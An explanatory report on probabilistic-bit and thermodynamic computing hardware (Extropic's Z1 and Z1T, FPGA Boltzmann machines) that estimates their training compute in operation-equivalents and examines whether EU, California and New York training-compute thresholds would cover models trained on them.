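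Extropic's first chip, X0, dates from early 2025 and tests the circuits individually. Extropic's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) also describes XTR-0, a desktop system that connects X0 chips to a conventional processor and an FPGA. Extropic has shipped dozens of these systems to early users. In one experiment, X0's p-bits supplied random numbers for two standard statistical methods, and the estimates agreed with those made using random numbers from software. This agreement confirms that the circuits produce usable randomness, but Extropic describes X0 as too small to be commercially useful.

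Its successor, Z1, is a full Ising machine on a chip. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) gives these figures:

| | Extropic's figure |
|---|---|
| P-bits on one chip | 269,568 |
| Neighbours of each p-bit | 16 |
| Sampling rate | over 50 MHz |
| Power | under 1 watt |
| Size | under 12 millimetres a side |
| P-bits on a server card with 16 chips | over 4 million |
| P-bits in the planned cluster | over 1 billion |
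| Early access to cards and cluster | 2027 |

If every p-bit updates 50 million times a second, one Z1 would make about 1.3×10¹³ flips a second. That would be 13 times the rate of the 18 FPGAs, on less than a thousandth of the power. But the Z1 figures are specifications for a chip whose finished design Extropic had only just sent to a factory, while people have already run the FPGA machine. The planned cluster would need about 3,700 chips on some 230 cards.

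The company's announcement lists 215,904 adjustable couplings for Z1, but a later technical post lists 2,135,904, and the smaller figure looks like a misprint. The larger one is almost certainly right, because each p-bit has 16 neighbours and each coupling joins two p-bits, which should give a total of a little over two million. With that many couplings, Z1 could hold a Boltzmann machine with about 70 times as many weights as the digit network.

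Normal Computing, another American company, also computes with electrical noise, but its circuits represent continuous quantities instead of two-valued units. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes its early hardware, which draws samples from bell-shaped distributions and does linear algebra. The paper suggests that small changes to the design could support generative diffusion models. In August 2025 the company announced that it had taped out CN101, a silicon chip aimed at linear algebra and random sampling. These operations could help with machine learning, but they don't amount to training a generative model.

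### Quantum annealers as samplers

The digit network's wiring pattern came from D-Wave, which builds quantum annealers from superconducting circuits cooled almost to absolute zero. Each circuit acts as a two-valued unit. An annealer begins with strong quantum fluctuations, slowly reduces them, and ends in a low-energy pattern. It is designed to find the lowest energy, but repeated runs give different patterns, whose frequencies often resemble a Boltzmann distribution. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have therefore used annealers for samples to train small Boltzmann machines, for instance on shrunken images of handwritten digits. As in the Santa Barbara experiment, a conventional processor updates the weights.

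The main difficulty is temperature. An FPGA keeps β, the inverse temperature, at 1 throughout training, whereas an annealer's effective β depends on its physics and on the weights it is running. If the weight between two units is 1.10 and β is 2 instead of 1, their correlation is 0.98 instead of 0.8. The processor would then adjust the weight to correct an error that the annealer introduced. Researchers can estimate the effective β and rescale the weights, but they must repeat this as the weights change.

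Quantum hardware has no clear advantage to offset this inconvenience. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* cites earlier experiments in which p-bit machines scaled as well as or better than quantum annealing on the same spin glasses.

Other Ising machines cannot serve as training samplers. *Probabilistic Algorithms for Ising Machines from Optimization to Generative AI* (Delacour, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many designs based on light, oscillators or other physical effects settle into good solutions without sampling from a known distribution. Some have reached 100,000 units. They are useful for optimisation, but the learning rule would give wrong corrections if it used their output. The size of an Ising machine is therefore a poor guide to whether it could train a generative model.

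### Where the training happened

Probabilistic hardware can supply the samples that determine each change to a generative model's weights during training, and it can run the trained model to produce images or text. Researchers can also simulate the hardware on a GPU and train a model there, intending to move the model to a real chip later. In that case, the GPU does all the training.

Delacour and colleagues wrote their 2026 review in Camsari's laboratory, so they had good reason to report any successes in training. The review deals mostly with optimisation, and the generative models it covers are mainly used to assist with that. For example, a network similar to a language model learns from an Ising machine's samples and then proposes large jumps between patterns, which speeds up the search for low energies. The clearest example of training on the hardware is neural quantum states, where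 Boltzmann machines learn to describe systems of interacting quantum particles. Delacour and colleagues report that linked FPGAs handled systems of several thousand particles, and that sampling took almost no time compared with the work done on the conventional processor.

Several hardware proposals are for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025), Whitelam designed an analogue machine whose natural fluctuations would turn noise into images of digits, and tested it in a digital simulation. In *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026), a neural network on a GPU estimates how to clean each part of the image, and a probabilistic computer samples the next, less noisy version. Extropic has published the most detailed designs, first for images and then, in *Z1T* (2026), for text.

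| Model | What did the training | What runs the finished model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara digit network | FPGA for samples, conventional processor for weights | the same FPGA | handwritten digits |
| Neural quantum states | several FPGAs for samples, conventional processor for weights | the same FPGAs | states of quantum systems |
| Whitelam's thermodynamic computer | digital simulation | analogue hardware, not yet built | digit-like images |
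| Denoising thermodynamic model | GPU simulation | a future TSU | pictures of clothing |
| Z1T | ordinary training, on hardware Extropic does not name | Z1 chips with an FPGA, from 2027 | text |

### Denoising thermodynamic models

Extropic's image design uses a chain of up to eight small Boltzmann machines to try to avoid the slow mixing that limits a single larger one (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025, *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*).

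The training procedure adds noise to each picture in stages until only random pixels remain. Each Boltzmann machine in the chain learns to undo one stage. To generate a picture, the first machine receives random pixels and samples a slightly cleaner version, the next machine cleans that, and so on. An extra connection ties each pixel to its value in the noisier picture, so the sample stays close to its input. Each machine therefore samples only from similar pictures, which takes relatively few sweeps.

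Each of the eight machines has a 70 by 70 grid of p-bits, in which each p-bit usually has 12 neighbours. The machines learn by much the same rule as the digit network, but training became unstable after a while because the hidden units developed patterns that mixed slowly. The researchers added a penalty for strong correlations among the units, and a program raised or lowered it according to how well each machine was mixing. With this penalty, image quality improved steadily throughout training.

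All of this took place in a GPU simulation, including the sampling. The largest model had about 50,000 units and produced black-and-white pictures from Fashion-MNIST. The paper's best-known result, that a chip of this kind could match GPU models with about 10,000 times less energy, concerns generating pictures with a finished model. It is also an estimate. The researchers multiply the number of p-bit updates by the energy each should take:

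8 machines × 250 sweeps × 4,900 p-bits × 2 femtojoules ≈ 20 nanojoules per picture

The 2 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) cover the random source, the circuit that sets its odds, the clock, and communication with neighbours. Jelinčič and colleagues measured how the random source behaves on a test chip, but estimated the energy from circuit simulations and physical models. For the GPU, they divided the number of operations by the manufacturer's peak efficiency, which understates the energy a GPU uses and so favours the GPU in the comparison. The estimate is limited because it covers a very simple task on a complete chip that had not been built.

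The advantage was much smaller on a harder task. For the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the researchers added a neural network that translated between photographs and patterns of p-bits. This hybrid matched a purely neural model with a network about ten times larger, and they estimate that the hybrid would use about a tenth of the energy. The neural network still needs ordinary arithmetic, so the hybrid's total energy use cannot fall below what that network consumes, however little the p-bits use.

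### Z1T, a language model for p-bits

Z1T adapts the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Most of a transformer's computation consists of weighted sums, and a p-bit can compute one indirectly. A p-bit with input I has an average state of tanh(I). If the input is the weighted sum of other p-bits, averaging many samples gives the tanh of that sum, which lies between −1 and 1. Neural networks can use this operation as one of their standard steps.

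Extropic assumes 32 samples per value, so the average has a typical error of about 0.18 for a p-bit with even odds. Each input number takes four p-bits, with fixed scales of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. A p-bit with 16 neighbours can therefore combine only four numbers, whereas a unit in an ordinary transformer layer of the same size would combine all 512. Z1T's designers accepted this limit and gave the remaining work to an FPGA.

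Extropic trained the networks in the usual way and measured the training compute in FLOP. Z1 won't be available until 2027, and the company doesn't mention using p-bits in training, so the work almost certainly ran on conventional processors. The best model reached a loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, of about 4.3 after about 2×10¹⁸ FLOP. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, scores about 3.4. These losses correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among 74 equally likely tokens for Z1T and 30 for GPT-2 small. Extropic extrapolates that Z1T would need about 9.5×10¹⁹ FLOP to match GPT-2 small, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary GPT-2 model. The losses leave out the rounding of values into groups of four p-bits, so they don't show how well the model would predict text on a real Z1.

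The energy savings are again estimates for running the finished model. They start from measurements of similar p-bits on X0. Extropic puts Z1T at 295 nanojoules per token, of which the Z1 chips use only 9 and the FPGA uses the rest. The comparison with an Nvidia H100 depends on how busy the GPU is:

| Share of the H100's peak speed in use | Estimated saving, Z1 and FPGA together | Estimated saving, layers on Z1 only |
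|---|---|---|
| 10% | 139 times | 4,680 times |
| 50% | 28 times | 935 times |
| 100% | 14 times | 468 times |

Extropic bases its claim of more than a hundredfold improvement on the top row. The company argues that GPUs often run very sparse models at the low efficiency shown there, and says around 40% is typical for large language models.

All these figures exclude the readout, the final step that turns the network's output into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The readout accounts for most of the computation in a model this small. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so with 512 numbers per token the readout takes about 51 million operations, compared with 23 million for everything before it. Extropic acknowledges that running the readout on the FPGA would raise its total to 136 microjoules per token. An H100 running at 10% of peak would need about 132 microjoules for the whole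 model, based on Extropic's own energy figure, so the saving would disappear. If a GPU handled the readout for both systems, Z1T would save about 30%.

This is partly due to the model's size. In a large language model, the readout is a small share of the total, so leaving it out would matter much less. Extropic's figure for the GPU also favours the GPU, because Extropic labels the arithmetic as 32-bit but uses an energy per operation that corresponds to Nvidia's advertised peak for an 8-bit format, which uses much less energy. However, the estimate excludes the energy for moving data between the FPGA and Z1, and Extropic has not worked out how many Z1 chips the model would need. Extropic also estimates that Z1T could be faster than an H100, at 17,000 tokens a second against a measured 9,764. That estimate likewise leaves out the readout, and it assumes that the GPU serves one stream of text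 at a time. The company accepts that a GPU would be far more efficient with many streams at once.

### How far behind the frontier

These models are far behind leading models in training compute and capability. Z1T's best runs took about 2×10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 250 million times larger. The digit network, which p-bits did help to train, misclassifies one digit in ten. Extropic describes leading models as having trillions of parameters and "Fields Medal-level mathematical intelligence".

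The gap seems unlikely to close quickly. The largest savings apply only to the work that p-bits do, and the rest soon accounts for most of the time or energy. In the digit run, sampling was already a small fraction of the total time. On CIFAR-10, an estimated 10,000-fold advantage shrank to about tenfold, and in Z1T the FPGA uses 97% of the energy even before the readout. Measured gains in present-day AI are also modest. Delacour and colleagues describe a method that replaces part of a language model's arithmetic with random sampling and speeds up that part by at most 1.5 times. Outside researchers cannot check Extropic's much larger numbers until they can run Z1 themselves.

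Extropic replies that small experiments may be a poor guide. Its summer 2026 announcement argues that many properties of deep learning appeared only when systems became large enough, and gives this as a reason for building the billion-p-bit cluster. The history of language models gives this some support, since few people looking at GPT-2 small in 2019 would have predicted what its successors can do. The cluster would also be a large increase in scale, with nearly 8 billion adjustable couplings at about two million per chip, as many as a small modern language model has weights.

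Language models improved steadily with size for years, and researchers could measure and extrapolate the trend. The comparable evidence for p-bits is mixed. Jelinčič and colleagues found that longer chains of Boltzmann machines made better pictures. Adding hidden units to each machine helped only if the units also had more neighbours, and otherwise it could make the pictures worse. Z1 fixes the number of neighbours at 16, however many chips a customer buys. The same researchers write that it would be naive to expect a network designed for easy wiring to handle arbitrarily complex data if it is simply scaled up on its own. They expect progress from hybrids, in which probabilistic chips work alongside neural networks on conventional processors.

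## Converting probabilistic updates into arithmetic operations

Builders of probabilistic machines count flips instead of the arithmetic operations used in compute rules. In 2019, Sutton and colleagues proposed flips per second as a measure for any Ising machine, regardless of its materials or the problem it was solving, and others in the field adopted it. *Self-correcting High-speed Opto-electronic Probabilistic Computer* (2025), which describes a machine with light-based sources of randomness, treats flips per second and energy per flip as the usual measures.

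Even among probabilistic machines, the energy and computation per flip vary. The light-based machine uses 4.9 nanojoules per flip, about 700,000 times what Extropic expects Z1 to use. A p-bit with 20 neighbours has to combine five times as many weights as one with four, but updating either counts as one flip.

To compare a p-bit machine with a training threshold, we need an operation-equivalent, which is the number of ordinary arithmetic operations that would reproduce a given number of flips. There are three reasonable ways to calculate it, and they give very different answers.

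### Three ways to count a flip

One can count a flip as zero operations, because on a chip like Z1 no processor executes an instruction to produce it. Each neighbour's state and weight determine how much current flows into a shared circuit, where the currents add up, and the resulting voltage sets the p-bit's odds. Camsari describes the aim of *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* as letting "the physics carry out the computation".

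The argument for a count of zero is weaker for Santa Barbara's FPGAs than for Z1, because the FPGAs carry out every step with digital logic, which is arithmetic even if none of it uses floating-point numbers. But even for Z1, Amico and colleagues list the energy of an "analog multiply-accumulate" circuit in every p-bit, so Extropic's own engineers describe the step as the operation that GPUs perform.

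One way to convert updates into operations is to count connections. To update, a p-bit multiplies each neighbour's state by a weight and adds the results, which takes one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, per incoming connection. So a p-bit with 16 neighbours performs 32 operations per update. Each connection works in both directions, so it counts each time either of its two p-bits updates. This method needs only the number of p-bits, the number of neighbours each has and their update rate. It leaves out generating the random number and computing the tanh function, much as the usual estimates for neural networks count only the weighted sums.

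The third method counts the operations a GPU would need to simulate the flip. On rough assumptions, generating a random number takes about 30 integer operations and evaluating tanh takes about 20. With the 32 operations for the neighbours, the total is about 80 per flip.

The amount of computation a GPU needs per update depends heavily on the network and the program. In *Breaking Performance Barriers*, Bisson, Bernaschi and colleagues (2025) simulated the simplest kind of Ising model, a square grid in which every unit has four neighbours and every weight is the same. They stored each unit as a single bit and packed 64 units into one computer word, so that fewer than 30 logical instructions update all 64. Generating random numbers was a major bottleneck, so they used a lookup table to halve the number needed. Their system of up to 72 Nvidia GPUs made 1.15×10¹⁴ flips a second. That is at least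 1.6 trillion per GPU, about 50 times the fastest GPU rate that Niazi and colleagues listed. The update loop uses only integers and logic, so a literal count of floating-point operations would be zero for this GPU program too.

An irregular network with varied weights is much harder for a GPU. The Santa Barbara laboratory tested the workstation card on its million-unit spin glass, and the card made 5×10¹⁰ flips a second. Nvidia rates that card at about 91 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so at peak speed it could have done about 1,800 operations in the time each flip took. Most of that capacity presumably sat idle while the card fetched weights and states from memory. Jelinčič and colleagues also report that GPUs run these networks inefficiently, because sparse connections do not suit hardware built for full tables of numbers.

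An equivalent based on GPU time also changes with network size. In *Predicting sampling advantage of stochastic Ising Machines for Quantum Simulations* (2025), a GPU program was competitive with one on a conventional processor only for networks with more than about 700 visible units. On smaller networks, the GPU would need more time for the same number of flips, so the operation-equivalent would rise even though the p-bit machine had done the same work.

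### The digit-recognition run

No published source converts the Santa Barbara digit run into operations, so the total here is an original calculation from the figures that Niazi and colleagues report. The network has 30,404 connections. Each one works in both directions, so a sweep takes 60,808 multiply-accumulates, or 121,616 operations. Over the whole run, that gives:

120,000 updates × 200,000 sweeps × 121,616 operations ≈ 2.9×10¹⁵ operations

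The European threshold of 10²⁵ is about 3.4 billion times higher than this. At the same rate, the FPGA would take more than 170,000 years to reach it.

The paper's figure of 30,404 "parameters" appears to count only connections, because that many connections would match the reported density of 0.33% of all possible pairs. If the figure included the 4,264 biases, only 26,140 connections would remain, or 0.29% of pairs. The count of updates should also include the clamped pixels. The researchers clamp them with a bias, so those p-bits keep updating even though their values should hardly ever change.

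Counting GPU work instead gives about 8×10¹⁵ operations if each flip counts as 80, or 1.9×10¹⁷ if each counts as 1,800. Even the highest figure is about 50 million times below the threshold, so a run of this size stays under it whichever method is used.

Even if flips count as zero, the conventional processor's operations still count, and their total could be surprisingly large. The published algorithm estimates correlations for every pair of p-bits, connected or not, by multiplying a table of sampled states by itself. If the processor read 1,000 samples per update (an assumed number), these multiplications would take about 4×10¹⁵ FLOP over the whole run, more than the connection count gives for all the sampling. A programmer could reduce this about 600-fold, to about 7×10¹² FLOP, by computing only the connected pairs, without changing what the network learns.

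### The planned cluster

Extropic's planned cluster of a billion p-bits is the first announced machine of this kind for which the method of counting could matter. If every p-bit has 16 neighbours and updates 50 million times a second, counting connections gives:

10⁹ p-bits × 5×10⁷ updates × 16 connections × 2 = 1.6×10¹⁸ operations a second

At that rate, the cluster would reach 10²⁵ operations in 72 days and 10²⁶ in about two years. It would be as fast as 1,600 GPUs averaging 10¹⁵ operations a second each, whereas OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra.

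The table compares the three methods, with the GPU method in two versions. Apart from the zero, all its figures are original estimates.

| Way of counting | Operations per flip | Digit run | Cluster, per second | Cluster reaches 10²⁵ in | Cluster reaches 10²⁶ in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | conventional processor's share only | 0 | never | never |
| Connections | 29 (digit run) or 32 (cluster) | 2.9×10¹⁵ | 1.6×10¹⁸ | 72 days | 2 years |
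| GPU, operations executed | about 80 | 8×10¹⁵ | 4×10¹⁸ | 29 days | 10 months |
| GPU, time at peak speed | about 1,800 | 1.9×10¹⁷ | 9×10¹⁹ | 1.3 days | 13 days |

The cluster's roughly 3,700 chips would draw less than 4 kilowatts, since Extropic gives a limit of one watt per chip. Sampling alone may take only about 350 watts, based on Amico and colleagues' figure of 7.09 femtojoules per flip. These totals leave out the host computers, the links between cards and the cooling. The figure per flip is also higher than Extropic's earlier estimate of 2 femtojoules. Including the energy used to move data, Amico and colleagues now expect a generated picture to take about ten times as much energy as the company first calculated.

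The number of neighbours is fairly certain. Extropic's later figure of 2,135,904 couplings per chip implies an average of 15.8 neighbours per p-bit, since p-bits at the edges have fewer. Using this average lowers the rate by only 1%. If the announcement's smaller figure were right, the 72 days would become about two years.

The update rate is much less certain. Z1 divides its p-bits into two groups that take turns updating. If 50 MHz is the rate at which the groups alternate, each p-bit updates only every second cycle, and the times double to 145 days and about four years. Amico and colleagues give an energy per p-bit for each cycle at 50 MHz, which suggests that every p-bit updates in every cycle. But they call 50 MHz a maximum, and elsewhere in the paper they expect one to ten million full sweeps a second. The cluster would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations at ten million sweeps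 a second, and about ten years at one million.

The difference may reflect two generations of circuit. Jelinčič and colleagues measured an earlier noise source whose output took about 100 nanoseconds to lose most of its correlation with its previous value, which would allow about ten million samples a second. Amico and colleagues write that the circuit has since become fast enough for 50 MHz. The cluster would also need links fast enough to match, and those on Santa Barbara's 18-FPGA machine were already too slow at three million updates a second.

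The calculation also assumes that the chips never stop sampling, but training must pause regularly to load new weights. Amico and colleagues recommend loading them no more than about once a second. The digit run used 200,000 sweeps per update, which Z1 could complete in four milliseconds. If the cluster trained this way and loaded weights once a second, it would sample only 0.4% of the time and take about 50 years to reach 10²⁵.

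The operators could fill the gap by sampling for the whole second, completing 50 million sweeps. The count would then reach 10²⁵ on schedule, but most of the extra sweeps might improve the network very little. Clamping a training example takes about as long as loading weights. At one example a second, a single network spread over the whole cluster would train on about six million examples in 72 days, roughly as many as were used in all of the digit network's training. The cluster could process more examples by running many small networks side by side, but each would have only a fraction of the billion p-bits.

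### Why equal counts can mean unequal capability

Training thresholds are based on the assumption that models trained with similar numbers of operations belong in roughly the same class. This is plausible for language models trained on GPUs, but a p-bit machine and a GPU could do very different amounts of useful work with the same number of operations.

One reason is that a flip produces little information. A p-bit adds up its inputs like a unit in an ordinary network, but it passes on one bit instead of a number that typically has 8 or 16. A program that needs such a number has to average many flips, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of flips. For a p-bit with even odds, an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 independent samples, so 10,000 operation-equivalents might replace one ordinary operation. The multiplications are also trivial, since multiplying a weight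 by +1 or −1 only sets its sign. Counting only the additions would halve the cluster's rate.

Low weight precision is a weak reason to discount a p-bit machine's operations, at least for networks as small as those tested. The FPGA's 10-bit weights fall between common GPU formats, and Niazi and colleagues trained a restricted Boltzmann machine to the same accuracy with 10-bit weights as with 64-bit ones. With seven bits or fewer, the sparse network could no longer complete a digit with half its pixels hidden.

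A much stronger reason is that successive samples resemble each other. The digit run used 100,000 sweeps without clamping for each update. With a mixing time of about 10,000 sweeps, these contained only about ten fully independent patterns, each of which took about 1.2 billion operation-equivalents. The sweeps in between still help average out noise, but they add much less information than the same number of independent samples would.

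If a network mixes slowly enough, more sampling may not help at all. Jelinčič and colleagues trained a single large Boltzmann machine on pictures of clothing and tracked how closely its samples still resembled earlier ones when each measurement ended. As training went on, the resemblance grew, the weight corrections became unreliable, and the pictures stopped improving and then got worse, even though the operation count kept rising. The researchers estimate that this machine would need several orders of magnitude more energy per picture than their chain of small ones on the same hardware. In their model, energy is proportional to the number of flips, so the operation count would differ by a similar factor. A count can therefore be a poor guide to capability even when comparing two p-bit models.

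Sparse connections limit what each operation can achieve. In a dense layer, every input affects every output in a single step. Z1's longest connection spans about four positions on a grid hundreds of p-bits wide, so one p-bit's influence needs many updates to cross the chip and weakens at each step.

Extropic's cluster would also spread its operations over fewer weights than a language model would. At the earlier ratio of 120 tokens per weight, a language model trained with 10²⁵ operations would have about 118 billion weights and learn from 14 trillion tokens. The cluster would have nearly 8 billion couplings and use each one about 15 times as often to reach the same total. Much of its count would come from repeatedly drawing new samples from a smaller model, which cannot replace more weights or more data.

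Extropic's picture generator allows a rough estimate of the gap. Making one picture takes about 9.8 million flips with 12 neighbours each, or 235 million operations by the connection count. The original estimate was 20 nanojoules per picture, 10,000 times less than a GPU model needs, which implies about 0.2 millijoules for the GPU. At its rated efficiency, an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU released in 2020, can do roughly ten million 32-bit operations with that much energy. The connection count therefore makes the p-bit machine's work look more than 20 times larger than the GPU's for pictures of similar quality.

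Counting connections produces the opposite error when the task itself is to sample from a sparse, irregular network, because the count leaves out generating random numbers and the time a GPU loses to awkward memory access. At the rate the Santa Barbara laboratory measured on its workstation card, matching the billion-p-bit cluster flip for flip would take about a million such cards. Matching the cluster's output of clothing pictures would take several hundred, if they ran an ordinary neural network at peak speed.

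## Whether training-compute thresholds would apply

Three laws impose duties on developers based on the number of operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. For probabilistic hardware, the type of operation each law counts matters more than the size of the threshold. The European threshold counts only floating-point operations, while the two American ones also count integer operations.

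### The European presumption

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for AI models on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who must assess and reduce large-scale risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents. A general-purpose model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This threshold is still in the official consolidated text after the 2026 amendments, as shown in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

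The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", and describes such a number as typically an integer scaled by an exponent. A floating-point chip would store 1.125, which is 9 × 2⁻³, as both the 9 and the −3, because the exponent can differ between numbers. The FPGA in the Santa Barbara digit experiment stored only the integers, because all its weights were multiples of an eighth and so shared the exponent −3. On its ordinary meaning, the definition excludes this fixed-point arithmetic.

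A regulator could reply that 9 × 2⁻³ is still an integer scaled by an exponent, even if the exponent never changes. That reading fits the wording, but a court would probably reject it. An ordinary integer can be written with an exponent of zero, so nearly every number in a computer would count as a floating-point number.

The word "assignment" makes the definition broader than engineering usage, because storing or copying a value also counts. This hardly changes the total for the digit run, where copying 30,404 weights to the FPGA 120,000 times adds about 3.6 billion assignments, roughly a millionth of the estimated operations for the sampling.

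A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training ends. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

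### Counting compute under the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission (2025) explained how to estimate training compute in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Under the Commission's general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, particularly compute that contributes directly to changes in its parameters. Sampling in a Boltzmann machine clearly contributes directly, because each weight correction is the difference between two averages of samples. The Commission also counts compute used to produce results that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 examples of private synthetic data and trains on the best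 ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By analogy, all 100,000 free-running sweeps per update in the digit run should count, even though the FPGA sent only some of the resulting states to the processor.

The guidelines exclude some repeated work, such as recalculating a network's intermediate values to save memory. A developer would have a weak case for arguing that many sweeps are redundant in the same way. Successive samples resemble each other, but extra sweeps still reduce the noise in the averages, whereas recalculation only reproduces values the computer has already calculated.

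Including the sampling still leaves the problem of expressing it in FLOP. The Commission offers two methods, one of which starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of "GPUs or other hardware units", L is how long they run, in seconds, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that speed in use. The phrase "other hardware units" extends the formula beyond GPUs, but a chip like Extropic's Z1 has no peak speed in FLOP per second. If a provider enters zero for H, the total is zero, no matter how many chips it uses or how long they run.

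The other method counts operations from the model's structure. For ordinary neural networks, the Commission multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, where a pass runs forwards and then backwards through the layers. A Boltzmann machine has no backward pass, but the Commission presents this formula as an example, so a provider could replace the pass with a sweep and count two operations per incoming connection at each update.

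Whichever method a provider uses, the Commission wants all operations counted equally, "independently of floating-point precision", so a 4-bit floating-point multiplication counts as much as a 64-bit one. The phrase "all operations" could include fixed-point operations, but the rest of the sentence is about precision, so it's unclear whether they count.

Providers may choose their own method if they judge its estimate accurate to within 30%. For Extropic's planned cluster, the conversions that give a nonzero number of operations differ by a factor of more than 50, so a 30% margin means little until someone decides what to count as an operation. Providers must also document their assumptions, so the Commission could at least check which conversion a provider had chosen.

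### European rules that do not depend on a count

A model can also enter the systemic-risk class without passing 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if suitable tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

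Annex XIII to the Act lists the criteria for designation. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, mentions the number of parameters, dataset size, training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The annex as adopted in 2024 also includes benchmark results and the number of users. It lets the Commission judge training compute from the estimated cost, time or energy of training instead of measuring it in FLOP.

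Energy use would be a poor substitute for an operation count on this hardware. Extropic's cluster would reach 10²⁵ operations in 72 days if every connection were counted, and its chips, drawing under 4 kilowatts, would use less than 7 megawatt-hours. The equivalent 1,600 GPUs, at 700 watts each, would use nearly 2,000 megawatt-hours. Training cost might also be misleading, because low running costs are the main attraction of probabilistic chips. Training time would look normal, and the parameter count would be fairly large because the cluster has nearly 8 billion couplings. The model's performance on benchmarks would be the best evidence.

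These provisions apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. By the connection count, the cluster would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 17 hours. But this criterion is only a guide, and what the model can do takes priority. A model that only plays chess or forecasts weather is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. The digit network and the Boltzmann machines that describe quantum systems are also outside the rules, however their training compute is counted.

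A capable general-purpose model trained on probabilistic chips could therefore be classified as having systemic risk under European law even if its training counted as zero floating-point operations. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they can predict when they will pass 10²⁵ operations, but they learn a model's capabilities mainly by testing it. Without an agreed way to count sampling, the Commission might not learn of such a model until its provider released it.

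Article 51 lets the Commission amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators as technology changes. The Commission could probably add an indicator suited to sampling hardware, but Article 51 does not let it rewrite the definition of a floating-point operation in Article 3. Another provision, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets the Commission specify how providers measure the compute and energy figures in their technical documentation. It could use that power to set a standard conversion for p-bits, at least for documentation.

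The current debate is about how high the threshold should be, not the unit it is measured in. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the industry expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months. Experts and governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. According to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission gave priority to reviewing the threshold and postponed work on systemic-risk criteria and energy reporting. For unusual hardware, the systemic-risk criteria would matter more than a new threshold.

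### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks.

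California's wording includes "integer" operations, so it covers the additions inside each p-bit on an FPGA. To add fixed-point weights of 9 eighths and 4 eighths, for example, the circuit adds the integers 9 and 4. The wording might also cover the steps that generate random numbers, though many of these shift or combine individual bits rather than add integers. Counting the random-number steps could change the total by a factor of two or three.

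California's law has no equivalent of the European power to designate a model. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations falls outside the law, even if it outperforms every model above the threshold. The legislature recognised part of this problem in its findings, writing that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that require further legislation.

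A developer's obligations also depend on its revenue. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Only developers above that revenue face civil penalties for breaking these duties, up to $1 million per violation. A start-up below it that trained an enormous model on its own probabilistic chips would have to report but would not face these penalties. How the chips' computation is counted would matter much more if a company like OpenAI bought them, because it would also have to follow a framework and could face penalties.

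California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It can recommend changes to the legislature but cannot change the threshold itself. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the law's scope, but lawmakers left that power out of the final version.

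New York uses the same unit, threshold and revenue test. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can issue rules to implement the law. It could perhaps use them to explain how to count integer operations on an FPGA, but it could not replace the unit in the statute. From 2028, it must also publish an annual report with any changes it recommends. The law exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models, which could matter because much of the work on p-bits happens in universities.

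An earlier version of the law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had broader wording and referred to 10²⁶ "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". Those two types were only examples, so a regulator could have argued that an analogue chip also performs computational operations. But this version also required the training compute to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Nobody rents out p-bit machines by the hour, so the cost would have been hard to calculate, and cheap hardware might have kept a run below $100 million even with a huge number of operations.

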